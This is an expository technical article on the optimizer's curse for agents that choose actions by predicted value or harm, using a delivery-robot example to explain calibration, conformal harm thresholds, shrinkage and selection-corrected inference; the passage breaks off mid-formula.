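# The optimizer's curse when agents choose actions by predicted value or safety

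## What does it mean to choose an action by its predicted value or safety?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option chosen for its good estimate to turn out worse than estimated. It can arise whenever someone compares uncertain estimates and picks the best one. It now matters in practice for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and carry them out on a phone, on a street or in a laboratory. The results of an action are rarely known in advance, so the agent chooses based on the output of a predictor, a model trained on past cases to estimate benefit or harm.

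For example, a delivery robot can take several routes to deliver a parcel. The two quantities that matter for each route are how much the delivery earns and how likely the robot is to hit a pedestrian.

### Actions, predictions and errors

Let $x$ be the situation (the address, the hour, the weather) and $a$ a candidate action, here a route. The action's true values are $v(x,a)$, the benefit it would deliver on average, and $h(x,a)$, the average harm, which for the robot is the probability of a collision. The predictor's estimates of these are $\hat v$ and $\hat h$, and the error is the estimate minus the true value, $\hat v - v$ or $\hat h - h$. A positive error in benefit or a negative error in harm makes the action look better than it is.

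A selection rule is the procedure the agent uses to pick one action from its candidates. A policy, $\pi(a \mid x)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $x$. The base distribution is the distribution of situations and actions that produced the training and calibration data, before any optimization. Suppose a human dispatcher chose the robot's routes out of habit for some years, and the predictor learned from those trips.

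On a given morning the predictor might return these (invented) figures:

| Route | Predicted earnings | Predicted collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping street | €8 | 7% |
| Canal path | €6 | 1% |
| Park path | €5 | 1.5% |
| Back lanes | €4 | 0.5% |

An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted value, $\arg\max_a \hat v(x,a)$, takes the shopping street. One that chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm, $\arg\min_a \hat h(x,a)$, takes the back lanes. A third rule combines the two by choosing the action with the highest predicted value among those whose predicted harm is at most some threshold $\tau$. Setting $\tau = 2\%$ rules out the shopping street, and the robot takes the canal path.

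Minimizing harm alone makes sense only if the robot has to deliver something, because otherwise it can avoid hitting anyone by staying in its depot. Designers of safeguards therefore tend to use a threshold. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built one for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A base policy proposes an action, and a harm predictor called the Guardian scores the risk of taking that action on the current screen. The action runs if the score is under the threshold. Otherwise a second model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies two limits to each candidate, one on its expected loss and one on the probability of a loss above a set size. The agent proceeds only if the candidate meets both limits and acting is no worse than abstaining.

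Loosening a safety threshold can bring an agent more reward at the risk of more harm, but loosening it too far can reduce the reward as well. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested a guardrail that rejected actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeded a cutoff. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, the agent earned more reward as the cutoff rose. This trend began to reverse at a cutoff of 0.1, because the agent so often died early and missed later rewards.

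A limit can also apply to a whole policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, state the goal as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(X,A)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,A)] \le \alpha,$$

where $r$ is reward, $\ell$ is loss and $\alpha$ is the risk the user will tolerate. This is a looser demand than a limit on every action, since a policy may take a few dangerous actions if the rest are safe enough.

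### Held-out tests and calibration

All of these rules depend on the predictor's accuracy, so the usual first step is to test it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the method to one trick, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything at all with the training set, and rank models on the test set. The split matters because a model tends to overfit, which makes its errors smaller on the training cases than on new ones. The robot's owner might keep 2,000 of the dispatcher's trips out of training and average the prediction error over them to estimate the expected error on further trips from the base distribution.

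A harm limit also needs calibrated scores, because a threshold of 2% is meaningful only if a score of 2% corresponds to a 2% risk. Raw scores often don't match risk in this way. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) describes an agent that restores damaged images with software tools, and warns that a predicted harm of 0.2 does not mean a 20% harm rate, because nobody had recalibrated the scores. The paper also reports a search for cutoffs that would keep the harm rate under 25% with 95% confidence. In four of five splits of the data, the cutoff was between 0.46 and 0.66, and in the fifth, no cutoff qualified.

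Calibration is agreement between predictions and outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid f(X)) = f(X).$$

Among all cases with a prediction of 20%, in other words, 20% turn out positive. To check this, one sorts held-out cases into bins by their predictions and compares the mean prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. For the robot's 2,000 held-out trips the result might look like this:

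| Predicted risk | Trips | Mean prediction | Collisions | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 1,200 | 1.0% | 12 | 1.0% |
| 2–5% | 500 | 3.0% | 16 | 3.2% |
| 5–10% | 200 | 7.0% | 13 | 6.5% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.0% | 19 | 19.0% |

The predicted and observed frequencies in each row agree closely. Weighting each row's gap by its share of the trips gives a binned calibration error of 0.15 percentage points. If they had differed more, the owner could have replaced every score in a bin with the observed frequency for that bin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this repair leaves an average calibration error of at most $\sqrt{K/(2n)}$ with $K$ bins and $n$ cases. For four bins and 2,000 trips, that is about 3 percentage points. The bound holds for any predictor and any distribution, as long as new cases come from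 the same distribution as the old ones.

Calibration is a fairly weak property. The 60 collisions in the table are 3% of all trips, so a predictor that returned 3% for every route on every day would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing a route. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) shows a real model that used none of its inputs and gave calibrated probabilities of finding cockroaches, but could not tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

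A well-calibrated row can also include a route that is much riskier than the row's average. Suppose that 100 of the 1,200 trips in the top row went along the canal at a true risk of 6.5%, while the other 1,100 carried a risk of 0.5%. The expected collisions are then 6.5 on the canal trips and 5.5 on the others, for a total of 12, which matches the table. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) makes the general point that calibration is a guarantee about a population of predictions. An easy case and a hard case may both get 70%, and calibration doesn't help tell them apart.

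### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses the uncertainty of any predictor as a set of possible outcomes, which contains the true outcome with a frequency the user chooses. The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps. Suppose the robot's owner has 99 held-out trips and wants a range that contains the true delivery time 90% of the time.

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a prediction misses. For delivery times, the gap in minutes between the predicted and the actual time will do.
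2. Compute the score for every trip in the calibration set, the 99 trips that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of misses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $n = 99$ this is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 4 minutes.
4. For a new trip, form the prediction set from all outcomes whose score would be no larger than that. If the prediction is 20 minutes, the set runs from 16 to 24.

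The guarantee comes from ranking the new trip's score together with the 99 others. If the new trip is no different in kind from the rest and no two scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is within the 4-minute threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the range has a 90% chance of covering the true time. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, though a bad predictor gives wide ranges. With fewer than nine trips at this $\alpha$, the rule in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the threshold infinite, so the set includes every outcome and is useless.

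The precise term for "no different in kind" is exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. If the 100 trips are exchangeable and each is written on a card, a person who sees the shuffled cards has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the new trip. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. In practice, according to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), the calibration scores must be representative of the scores the system will encounter in deployment.

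The guarantee is marginal coverage, $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$, where $C(X)$ is the prediction set. It holds on average over all cases and over the random choice of calibration trips, so coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage for independent data. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration trips and about 0.3 with 9,999.

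Conditional coverage is the stronger property that coverage holds for each particular case or group, $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha$. If 80% of trips happen by day with 95% coverage and 20% by night with 70%, marginal coverage is 90% even though coverage at night is much lower. Using separate quantiles for day and night would fix this. When situations vary endlessly, no such fix is available in general without further assumptions or very wide sets.

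A similar count can set a harm threshold. Feng and colleagues score $n$ held-out actions with known outcomes and take the highest threshold for which $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $k$ is the number of harmful actions the threshold would have allowed and $\alpha$ is the maximum acceptable rate of harm. With 99 actions and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ can be at most 4. Under exchangeability, the expected rate of harmful executed actions is then at most $\alpha$.

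Feng and colleagues' loss averages over all proposed actions, including the blocked ones, although they describe a 1% budget as keeping harm to 1% of autonomous actions. If the agent executes only half of what the base policy proposes, a 1% budget allows harm in 2% of the actions it executes. *CASEL* (2026), a comparable scheme for agents that use software tools, directly bounds the harm rate among executed actions, which seems closer to what a user would want to know. Its simplest bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance.

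### How far a new policy has moved

When a selection rule replaces the dispatcher's habits, the robot takes some routes more often than before. The likelihood ratio, $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, is how often the new policy $\pi$ takes an action relative to the old policy $\pi_0$. If the dispatcher sent 5% of trips along the canal and the new policy sends 50%, that route's ratio is 10.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios over the actions the new policy takes, $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x))]$. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and about 0.83 in the canal example if the other routes keep their relative shares.

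Likelihood ratios let old data speak to a new policy's risk. Prinster and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(X,A)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{\pi_0(A \mid X)}\,\ell(X,A)\right],$$

by which each of the dispatcher's canal trips counts ten times in an estimate of the new policy's harm. It works only for actions that the old policy sometimes took. They also note that a cap on the ratio puts a cap on the KL divergence. Feng and colleagues propose weights of the same kind for phones, so that calibration cases from an app count for more if the app is more common in use than it was in the calibration data.

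### The cases the agent selects

Held-out error, the calibration table and marginal coverage are all averages over the base distribution, but the robot acts on the trips it selects. In the example above, it takes the canal path because the predicted risk of 1% is under the 2% limit, although the true risk is 6.5%. The top row of the table is accurate on average because it includes 1,100 safer trips, which do not reduce the risk to a pedestrian on the canal path.

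Angelopoulos and colleagues raise the same problem for drug screening. If a laboratory follows up only the candidates with a high predicted effect, prediction intervals that cover 90% of all candidates may cover far fewer of the ones it follows up. The problem also arises when choosing whole policies. Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the risk of many policies and deploying the most aggressive one that still looks safe favors policies whose risk has been underestimated. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines a more suitable measure for selected cases, selection-conditional coverage, which is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome given that the selection rule picked the case. When does a predictor's good performance on the base distribution carry over to the actions an agent takes because of its predictions?

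## Why is the best-looking option overestimated even when the estimates are unbiased?

An option can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because its estimate is too high. The top options therefore tend to be overestimated, even if any given estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

Bidders ran into this problem before decision analysts did. When several oil companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own geologists, the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Its geologists probably overestimated the oil the most. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote about such bidding in 1971, and economists call the effect the winner's curse. A bidder who ignores what winning implies about the estimate will bid too much, and the expected loss grows with the number of competitors, as *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the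 Winner's Curse* explains. In 1984, Harrison and March studied decision makers who face no rival bidders. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the actual and estimated value of a choice.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its present name and proved that it results from choosing. Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently published a similar analysis for decision trees a year later. Their analysis attracted only three citations in almost 20 years, according to *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post about it.

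### The proof

Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the true values of $n$ options and $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_n$ their estimates. Smith and Winkler assume that each estimate is unbiased, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_i \mid v] = v_i$, so that its errors would average out to zero if someone could repeat the estimation many times. (A learned model can also have errors that repetition does not remove, which are a separate problem.) Call the option with the highest estimate $i^*$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

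$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat v_b] \;=\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_{i^*}].$$

The first inequality holds because $i^*$ has the highest estimate, the equality because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased, and the last inequality because $b$ has the highest true value. The expected disappointment, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*}]$, is therefore never negative. It is zero only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out.

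The proof works because $i^*$ depends on the estimates but $b$ does not. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent. The proof also applies to harm, with the signs reversed. If the delivery robot takes the route with the lowest predicted collision risk, the true risk of that route is on average at least as high as predicted.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options each have a true value of exactly zero, and their estimates are independent normal draws with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 and is positive unless all three are negative, which happens one time in eight. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect a disappointment equal to 85% of the standard deviation of a single estimate. If three routes each earn €5 and the estimates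 have a standard deviation of €1, the highest estimate will average €5.85.

Disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then easier to find. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. The figures for disappointment in their 2006 paper were wrong because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published the right ones:

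| Separation $\Delta$ | Probability of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

At a separation of 1.0, the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper reported, so the effect fades much more slowly with increasing separation than the paper suggested.

Disappointment also grows with the number of options. For options of equal true value it is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's table, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With 30 options it is about 2. A short argument gives the rate for large $n$. Let the errors $e_i$ be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

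$$e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_i e_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_i}\big] \;=\; n\,e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i] \le \ln n/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

If the errors are independent, the true average slowly approaches this bound as $n$ grows. For a thousand options, the bound is 3.72 standard deviations of the noise and the true average is 3.24. For a million, they are 5.26 and 4.86. Searching a thousand times as many options therefore adds only about 1.6 standard deviations of disappointment. This slow growth depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, and heavier tails can make it much faster.

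Errors that the options share cause less overestimation. Smith and Winkler describe several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good and none gains an advantage. In a smaller example of theirs, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the average disappointment is zero.

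### Noisy options win too often

So far, the estimates for all options have been equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, the choice can also get worse, because a noisier estimate is more likely to be far above the truth.

A reader's comment under Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is reliably labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two random numbers from 1 to 20. The commenter generated nine such labels: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than the label indicated and 5 fewer than the reliably labeled box holds. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* summarizes a related result from Denrell and Liu (2012), that the option with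 the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong choice if reliability varies enough between options.

The robot faces the same risk with any route that the dispatcher seldom used. The predictor has few trips to learn from on such a route, so its estimate is noisier and the route is more likely to rank first.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Suppose the true earnings of routes in a city are normally distributed around €5 with a standard deviation of €1, and the estimates have normal errors with the same standard deviation. Repeated estimates of a route that truly earns €5 average €5. But the routes estimated at €7 truly earn only €6 on average. Routes that earn €7 are rarer than routes that earn €6, so an estimate of €7 more often comes from a worse route that was overestimated than from a better route that was underestimated.

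These are two different properties. An estimate is unbiased given the truth if $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_i \mid v] = v_i$, and this is the property that permits the optimizer's curse. An estimate $u_i$ is correct given the estimates if

$$u_i = \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_n].$$

When choosing, the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so Smith and Winkler argue for averaging over the possible true values with the estimates held fixed. Calibration also concerns the average outcome for a given prediction, but it is a weaker condition because it considers each prediction separately, while a selection rule compares all of them.

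### Shrinkage

To compute $u_i$, one needs a prior, which is a distribution of true values before anyone sees the estimates. Let the prior be normal with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let the estimate of option $i$ have independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $v_i$ after seeing $\hat v_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_i-m)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(\hat v_i - v_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

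The exponent is quadratic in $v_i$, so the result is again a normal distribution. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its mean:

$$u_i = \alpha_i \hat v_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,m, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate toward the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the harder it pulls. Here is the calculation for the robot's four routes, with a prior mean of €5, a prior standard deviation of €1 and invented noise levels:

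| Route | Estimate | Noise (standard deviation) | $\alpha$ | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping street | €8 | €2 | 0.2 | €5.60 |
| Canal path | €6 | €0.50 | 0.8 | €5.80 |
| Park path | €5 | €1 | 0.5 | €5.00 |
| Back lanes | €4 | €1 | 0.5 | €4.50 |

After shrinkage, the canal path ranks above the shopping street. If all four estimates had been equally noisy, shrinkage would have left the ranking unchanged and only lowered the winner's estimated value. That could still matter if the robot had to decide whether to make the trip at all.

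The shrunken estimates survive selection for a simple reason. Suppose the agent picks the option $i^*$ with the highest $u_i$. Once the estimates are known, so is $i^*$, and the average true value of that option given the estimates is $u_{i^*}$ by definition. Averaging over all possible estimates gives

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{i^*} - u_{i^*}] = 0.$$

The same argument applies to any other rule that uses only the estimates, such as taking the lowest value or everything above a threshold. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that, on average, choosing by $u_i$ also gives a true value at least as high as choosing by the raw estimates.

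The post also raises a puzzle about very wide priors. With such a prior, $\alpha_i$ is close to 1, so the shrunken estimates are almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the shrunken ones are free of the curse. This is possible because a wide prior, if it is correct, means that the true values lie far apart. The best option is then nearly always chosen, as in the bottom row of the separation table, and there is little disappointment for shrinkage to remove.

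### Where does the prior come from?

The proof requires the agent's prior to match the actual distribution of true values, and Ben-Haim objects that nobody explains where to get such a prior. Suppose the robot's owner believes that routes vary with a standard deviation of €2 when it is actually €1, and that the noise also has a standard deviation of €1. The owner then uses $\alpha = 0.8$ instead of 0.5. For a route with an estimate €3 above the mean, the owner expects €2.40 above the mean but gets €1.50 on average. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, this is the usual kind of mistake, because ignorance leads people to choose priors that are too wide.

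The shape of the prior can also be wrong, and this matters most at the extremes, where selected options lie and past cases are few. One remedy is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) tested it in simulations based on American data about which neighborhoods help poor children earn more as adults. The usual version of empirical Bayes assumes a normal prior, which fitted these data imperfectly. This version reduced the winner's curse, but its intervals for the selected neighborhoods contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. Coverage tended to be lower where the normal distribution fitted worse.

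One reply to the objection is that using the raw estimates gives the same answer as using the formula with an infinitely wide prior, under which a route that earns €5,000 is as plausible as one that earns €5. An imperfect prior can easily be better than that. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a study at Amazon of the measured benefits of new website features, simulated several kinds of wrong priors and found that the Bayesian estimates were still generally better than the uncorrected ones. This is good evidence that a moderately wrong prior still helps, but it doesn't rule out cases like the neighborhoods, where the average improves but particular intervals remain badly wrong.

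Ben-Haim's own proposal does without a prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value $v_c$ and picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the largest margin before the value falls below it. If $s_i$ is the typical size of the error, this margin is

$$\frac{\hat v_i - v_c}{s_i}.$$

For a minimum of €4, the shopping street scores $(8-4)/2 = 2$ and the canal path scores $(6-4)/0.5 = 4$, so the robot takes the canal path. For a minimum of €5.50, the scores are 1.25 and 1, so it takes the shopping street. A lecture by Ben-Haim (2024), also called *The Optimizer's Curse*, states that under fairly general conditions this rule maximizes the probability of reaching the minimum, even though the decision maker does not know the distributions. The rule still requires the relative sizes of the errors, and it does not predict what the chosen option will deliver.

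### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues use a different method, which needs no prior. They keep the option with the highest estimate, then correct that estimate and its confidence interval to account for how the option was selected.

Their main example is JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed little effect on earnings, but the thirteenth, in San Jose, raised them by more than $6,500 over two years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the original trial, the standard estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

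The correction accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up's estimate was $2,000, the winner's must have been higher, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below $2,000. Andrews and colleagues find the true effect that would make the observed estimate the median of this truncated curve. Given which site won, this corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The correction is small when the winner is far ahead, because the cutoff removes almost none of the curve, but when the top two estimates are close, the confidence interval can become extremely wide. They therefore recommend a hybrid interval, which limits the width using a second interval that is valid for all the options at once. The hybrid's guarantee holds on average over possible winners, not for each winner separately.

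Applied to the real JOBSTART data, the corrections changed little. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failure to repeat San Jose's success, and that the programs probably had different effects. The corrections mattered more for neighborhoods. These are their averages over 50 urban areas for the gain in a child's adult income rank from moving to a selected neighborhood:

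| Method | Estimated gain (percentile points) | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional on the winners | 8.19 | 21.46 |

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the selection, which gives shorter intervals than existing methods. The paper reports that the selected options are nearly as good as those from an ordinary ranking. The method also applies to the top-ranked models on AI leaderboards.

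A simpler solution is to split the data, choose the winner on one half and estimate its value on the other. The second half has no influence on the choice, so selection does not bias the estimate. But choosing with only half the data leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

### The winner's value or the best choice

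Splitting therefore improves the forecast and harms the decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make this conflict precise by separating three quantities. The selective winner's curse, $\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*}$, compares the winning estimate with the winner's true value, and its average is Smith and Winkler's disappointment. The global winner's curse, $\hat v_{i^*} - v_b$, compares the winning estimate with the value of the truly best option. Regret, $v_b - v_{i^*}$, is the value lost by not choosing the best option. It follows that

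$$\text{selective curse} = \text{global curse} + \text{regret}.$$

For Smith and Winkler's three options at a separation of 1.0, the averages are 0.54, 0.22 and 0.32. So the 0.22 in the 2006 paper, though a mistake there, is the correct figure for the global curse.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and compared nine ways of correcting the result. They recommend cross-fitting to estimate the winner's value when the treatments are similar. This method splits the data, uses each half once for choosing and once for estimating, and averages the two results. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments were far apart. For choosing a treatment, they recommend picking the highest raw average from all the data, however far apart the treatments are. For example, if two treatments differ by half a standard deviation and 50 people receive each, their formula gives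 a 0.6% chance of picking the worse one. Choosing on half the data raises that chance to 3.9%.

The two treatments in these simulations had equally noisy estimates, so shrinkage could not have changed their ranking the way it changed the ranking of the robot's routes. When the noise is unequal, an agent can't safely rely on the raw ranking. An agent with a harm limit also needs a corrected estimate of the chosen action's risk, because it can't tell from a ranking alone whether that action meets the limit.

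## Why does a predictor that passed its held-out tests fail on the choices it guides?

Suppose a safety model gives many actions a rating of "1% harm". Of these actions, 1% always cause harm and the other 99% never do, so the rating is exactly calibrated, and a large enough held-out test will confirm it. An agent now draws 100 independent candidates with this rating and takes the one that scores highest on its goal. If the harmful actions also score highest on the goal, perhaps because the fastest way to deliver a parcel is straight through a crowd, the agent takes a harmful action whenever the 100 candidates include one. The probability of that is

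$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

With ten candidates it is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

A new safety model trained on fresh data could rate each action just as the original did, pass the same test and lead the agent to the same harmful choices, because random noise does not cause this failure.

### When calibration survives selection

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive the exact condition under which a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection. Let $S$ be the predicted probability, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $R = Y - S$ the difference. Let $A = 1$ if the selection rule picks the case. Among cases with the same score,

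$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A=1, S] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, A \mid S)}{\mathbb{P}(A=1 \mid S)}.$$

For a calibrated score, the first term on the right is zero. The score therefore stays calibrated among chosen actions if and only if the covariance is also zero, meaning that selection favors neither better nor worse outcomes among cases with equal scores. In the opening example, each candidate has a 1% chance of being chosen and a 0.63% chance of being both harmful and chosen. The covariance is about $0.0063 - 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0062$. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.62, so the harm rate among chosen actions is 62 percentage points above the rating.

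The covariance is zero when the candidates are independent draws from the base distribution and the agent chooses by the prediction alone. Of the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, only the chosen candidate's own score, $S_{i^*}$, then carries information about its outcome, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{i^*} \mid S_1, \dots, S_n] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{i^*} \mid S_{i^*}] = S_{i^*}.$$

An agent that chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted harm among such candidates gets, on average, the harm predicted. This avoids the optimizer's curse for the same reason that correctly shrunken estimates do.

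This works only if the draws are fresh. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for product experiments at Meta. A Bayesian estimate of each effect needs no correction for selection if the company tests many different changes and launches the winners, but it does if the company tests one change several times and keeps only the favorable tests.

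Selection can use information beyond the score without spoiling calibration, provided the score already reflects that information. If the robot's risk model fully accounts for crowds, choosing a route by its speed does not spoil the calibration, even though the fast routes are the crowded ones. Somani and colleagues tested this on advertising data from the company Criteo, with a selector that kept 10% of the cases. When the selector and the score used the same features, selection moved the average gap between outcomes and predictions by less than 1 percentage point. When the selector had features that the score lacked, the gap moved by about 7 points. In a second dataset, of video recommendations, the gap moved by less than 1 point with either selector, so extra information does not always have a large effect.

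These conditions explain why calibration is a strong guarantee for some decisions and a weak one for others. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor is trustworthy for every decision maker who maximizes a payoff, such as someone who uses the chance of rain to decide whether to take an umbrella. That person decides from the forecast alone, whereas the agent in the opening example also uses a goal score, which contains information about harm that the safety rating lacks.

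### What breaks it

Selection most clearly breaks calibration when it uses information correlated with the predictor's error. Somani and colleagues found this in a large commercial advertising system, where a model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search and later stages filter the ads before an auction. Before filtering, the model's binned calibration error was under 2 percentage points in both regions they studied. Filtering raised it to about 8 points with no change to the model, because among ads with similar scores, the filters kept the less relevant ones.

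Other candidates' scores can also provide such information. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a verifier that rates how likely an answer is to be correct. Of single answers rated 80–90%, 92% were correct. When the verifier picked the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the winners in that range were correct. The choice depended only on the verifier's scores, but the 32 answers addressed the same problem, so they were not independent. On an easy problem the best of 32 would probably score above 90%, so a winner at 85% is a sign of a hard problem.

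Calibrating the verifier on single answers did not fix its overconfidence in selected answers. With 16 candidates, the scores of the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairings of an answer-writing model with a verifier. The researchers also set acceptance thresholds meant to keep errors below 5%, and certified them on single answers with a 95% confidence test. After selection from 16 candidates, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings.

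Candidates from outside the base distribution are a separate problem. If the dispatcher never sent the robot through the railway yard, the calibration table contains no trips through it. A predicted risk of 0.2% there could then be wrong by any amount, and choosing by the prediction alone does not guard against that error.

Finally, real predictors are only approximately calibrated, and their errors may be concentrated in rare cases. Suppose a harm predictor gives its lowest rating, a 0.1% chance of harm, to one action in 10,000, and half of those actions are harmful. They add only 0.005 percentage points to the average calibration error, and a held-out set of 2,000 actions has an 82% chance of containing none of them. But an agent that searches 10,000 independent candidates for the lowest predicted harm has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it does, it will choose one of them, and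 that choice will be harmful half the time.

### Noise and bias

Noise and bias both cause the optimizer's curse, and they need different remedies. Noise is the part of an error that changes from sample to sample, and bias is the part that stays the same after retraining on new data.

Smith and Winkler's proof concerns noise, which is enough to cause the curse when the same sample is used to choose a decision and to evaluate it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies this case for decisions whose cost is a known function of a random quantity, such as tomorrow's share prices. Held-out data correct the overestimate, and the paper also derives a formula that estimates its size and subtracts it. Both methods work because the cost function is known, so one day's prices are enough to compute what any portfolio would have earned. A delivery along the canal, by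 contrast, doesn't directly measure what the park path would have earned.

Someone who wants to know the value of a new delivery policy must therefore fill in the missing outcomes, usually with the predictor itself. For a policy $\pi$ chosen on separate data, this forecast exceeds the policy's true value on average by

$$\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\big(\hat v(X,a) - v(X,a)\big)\Big],$$

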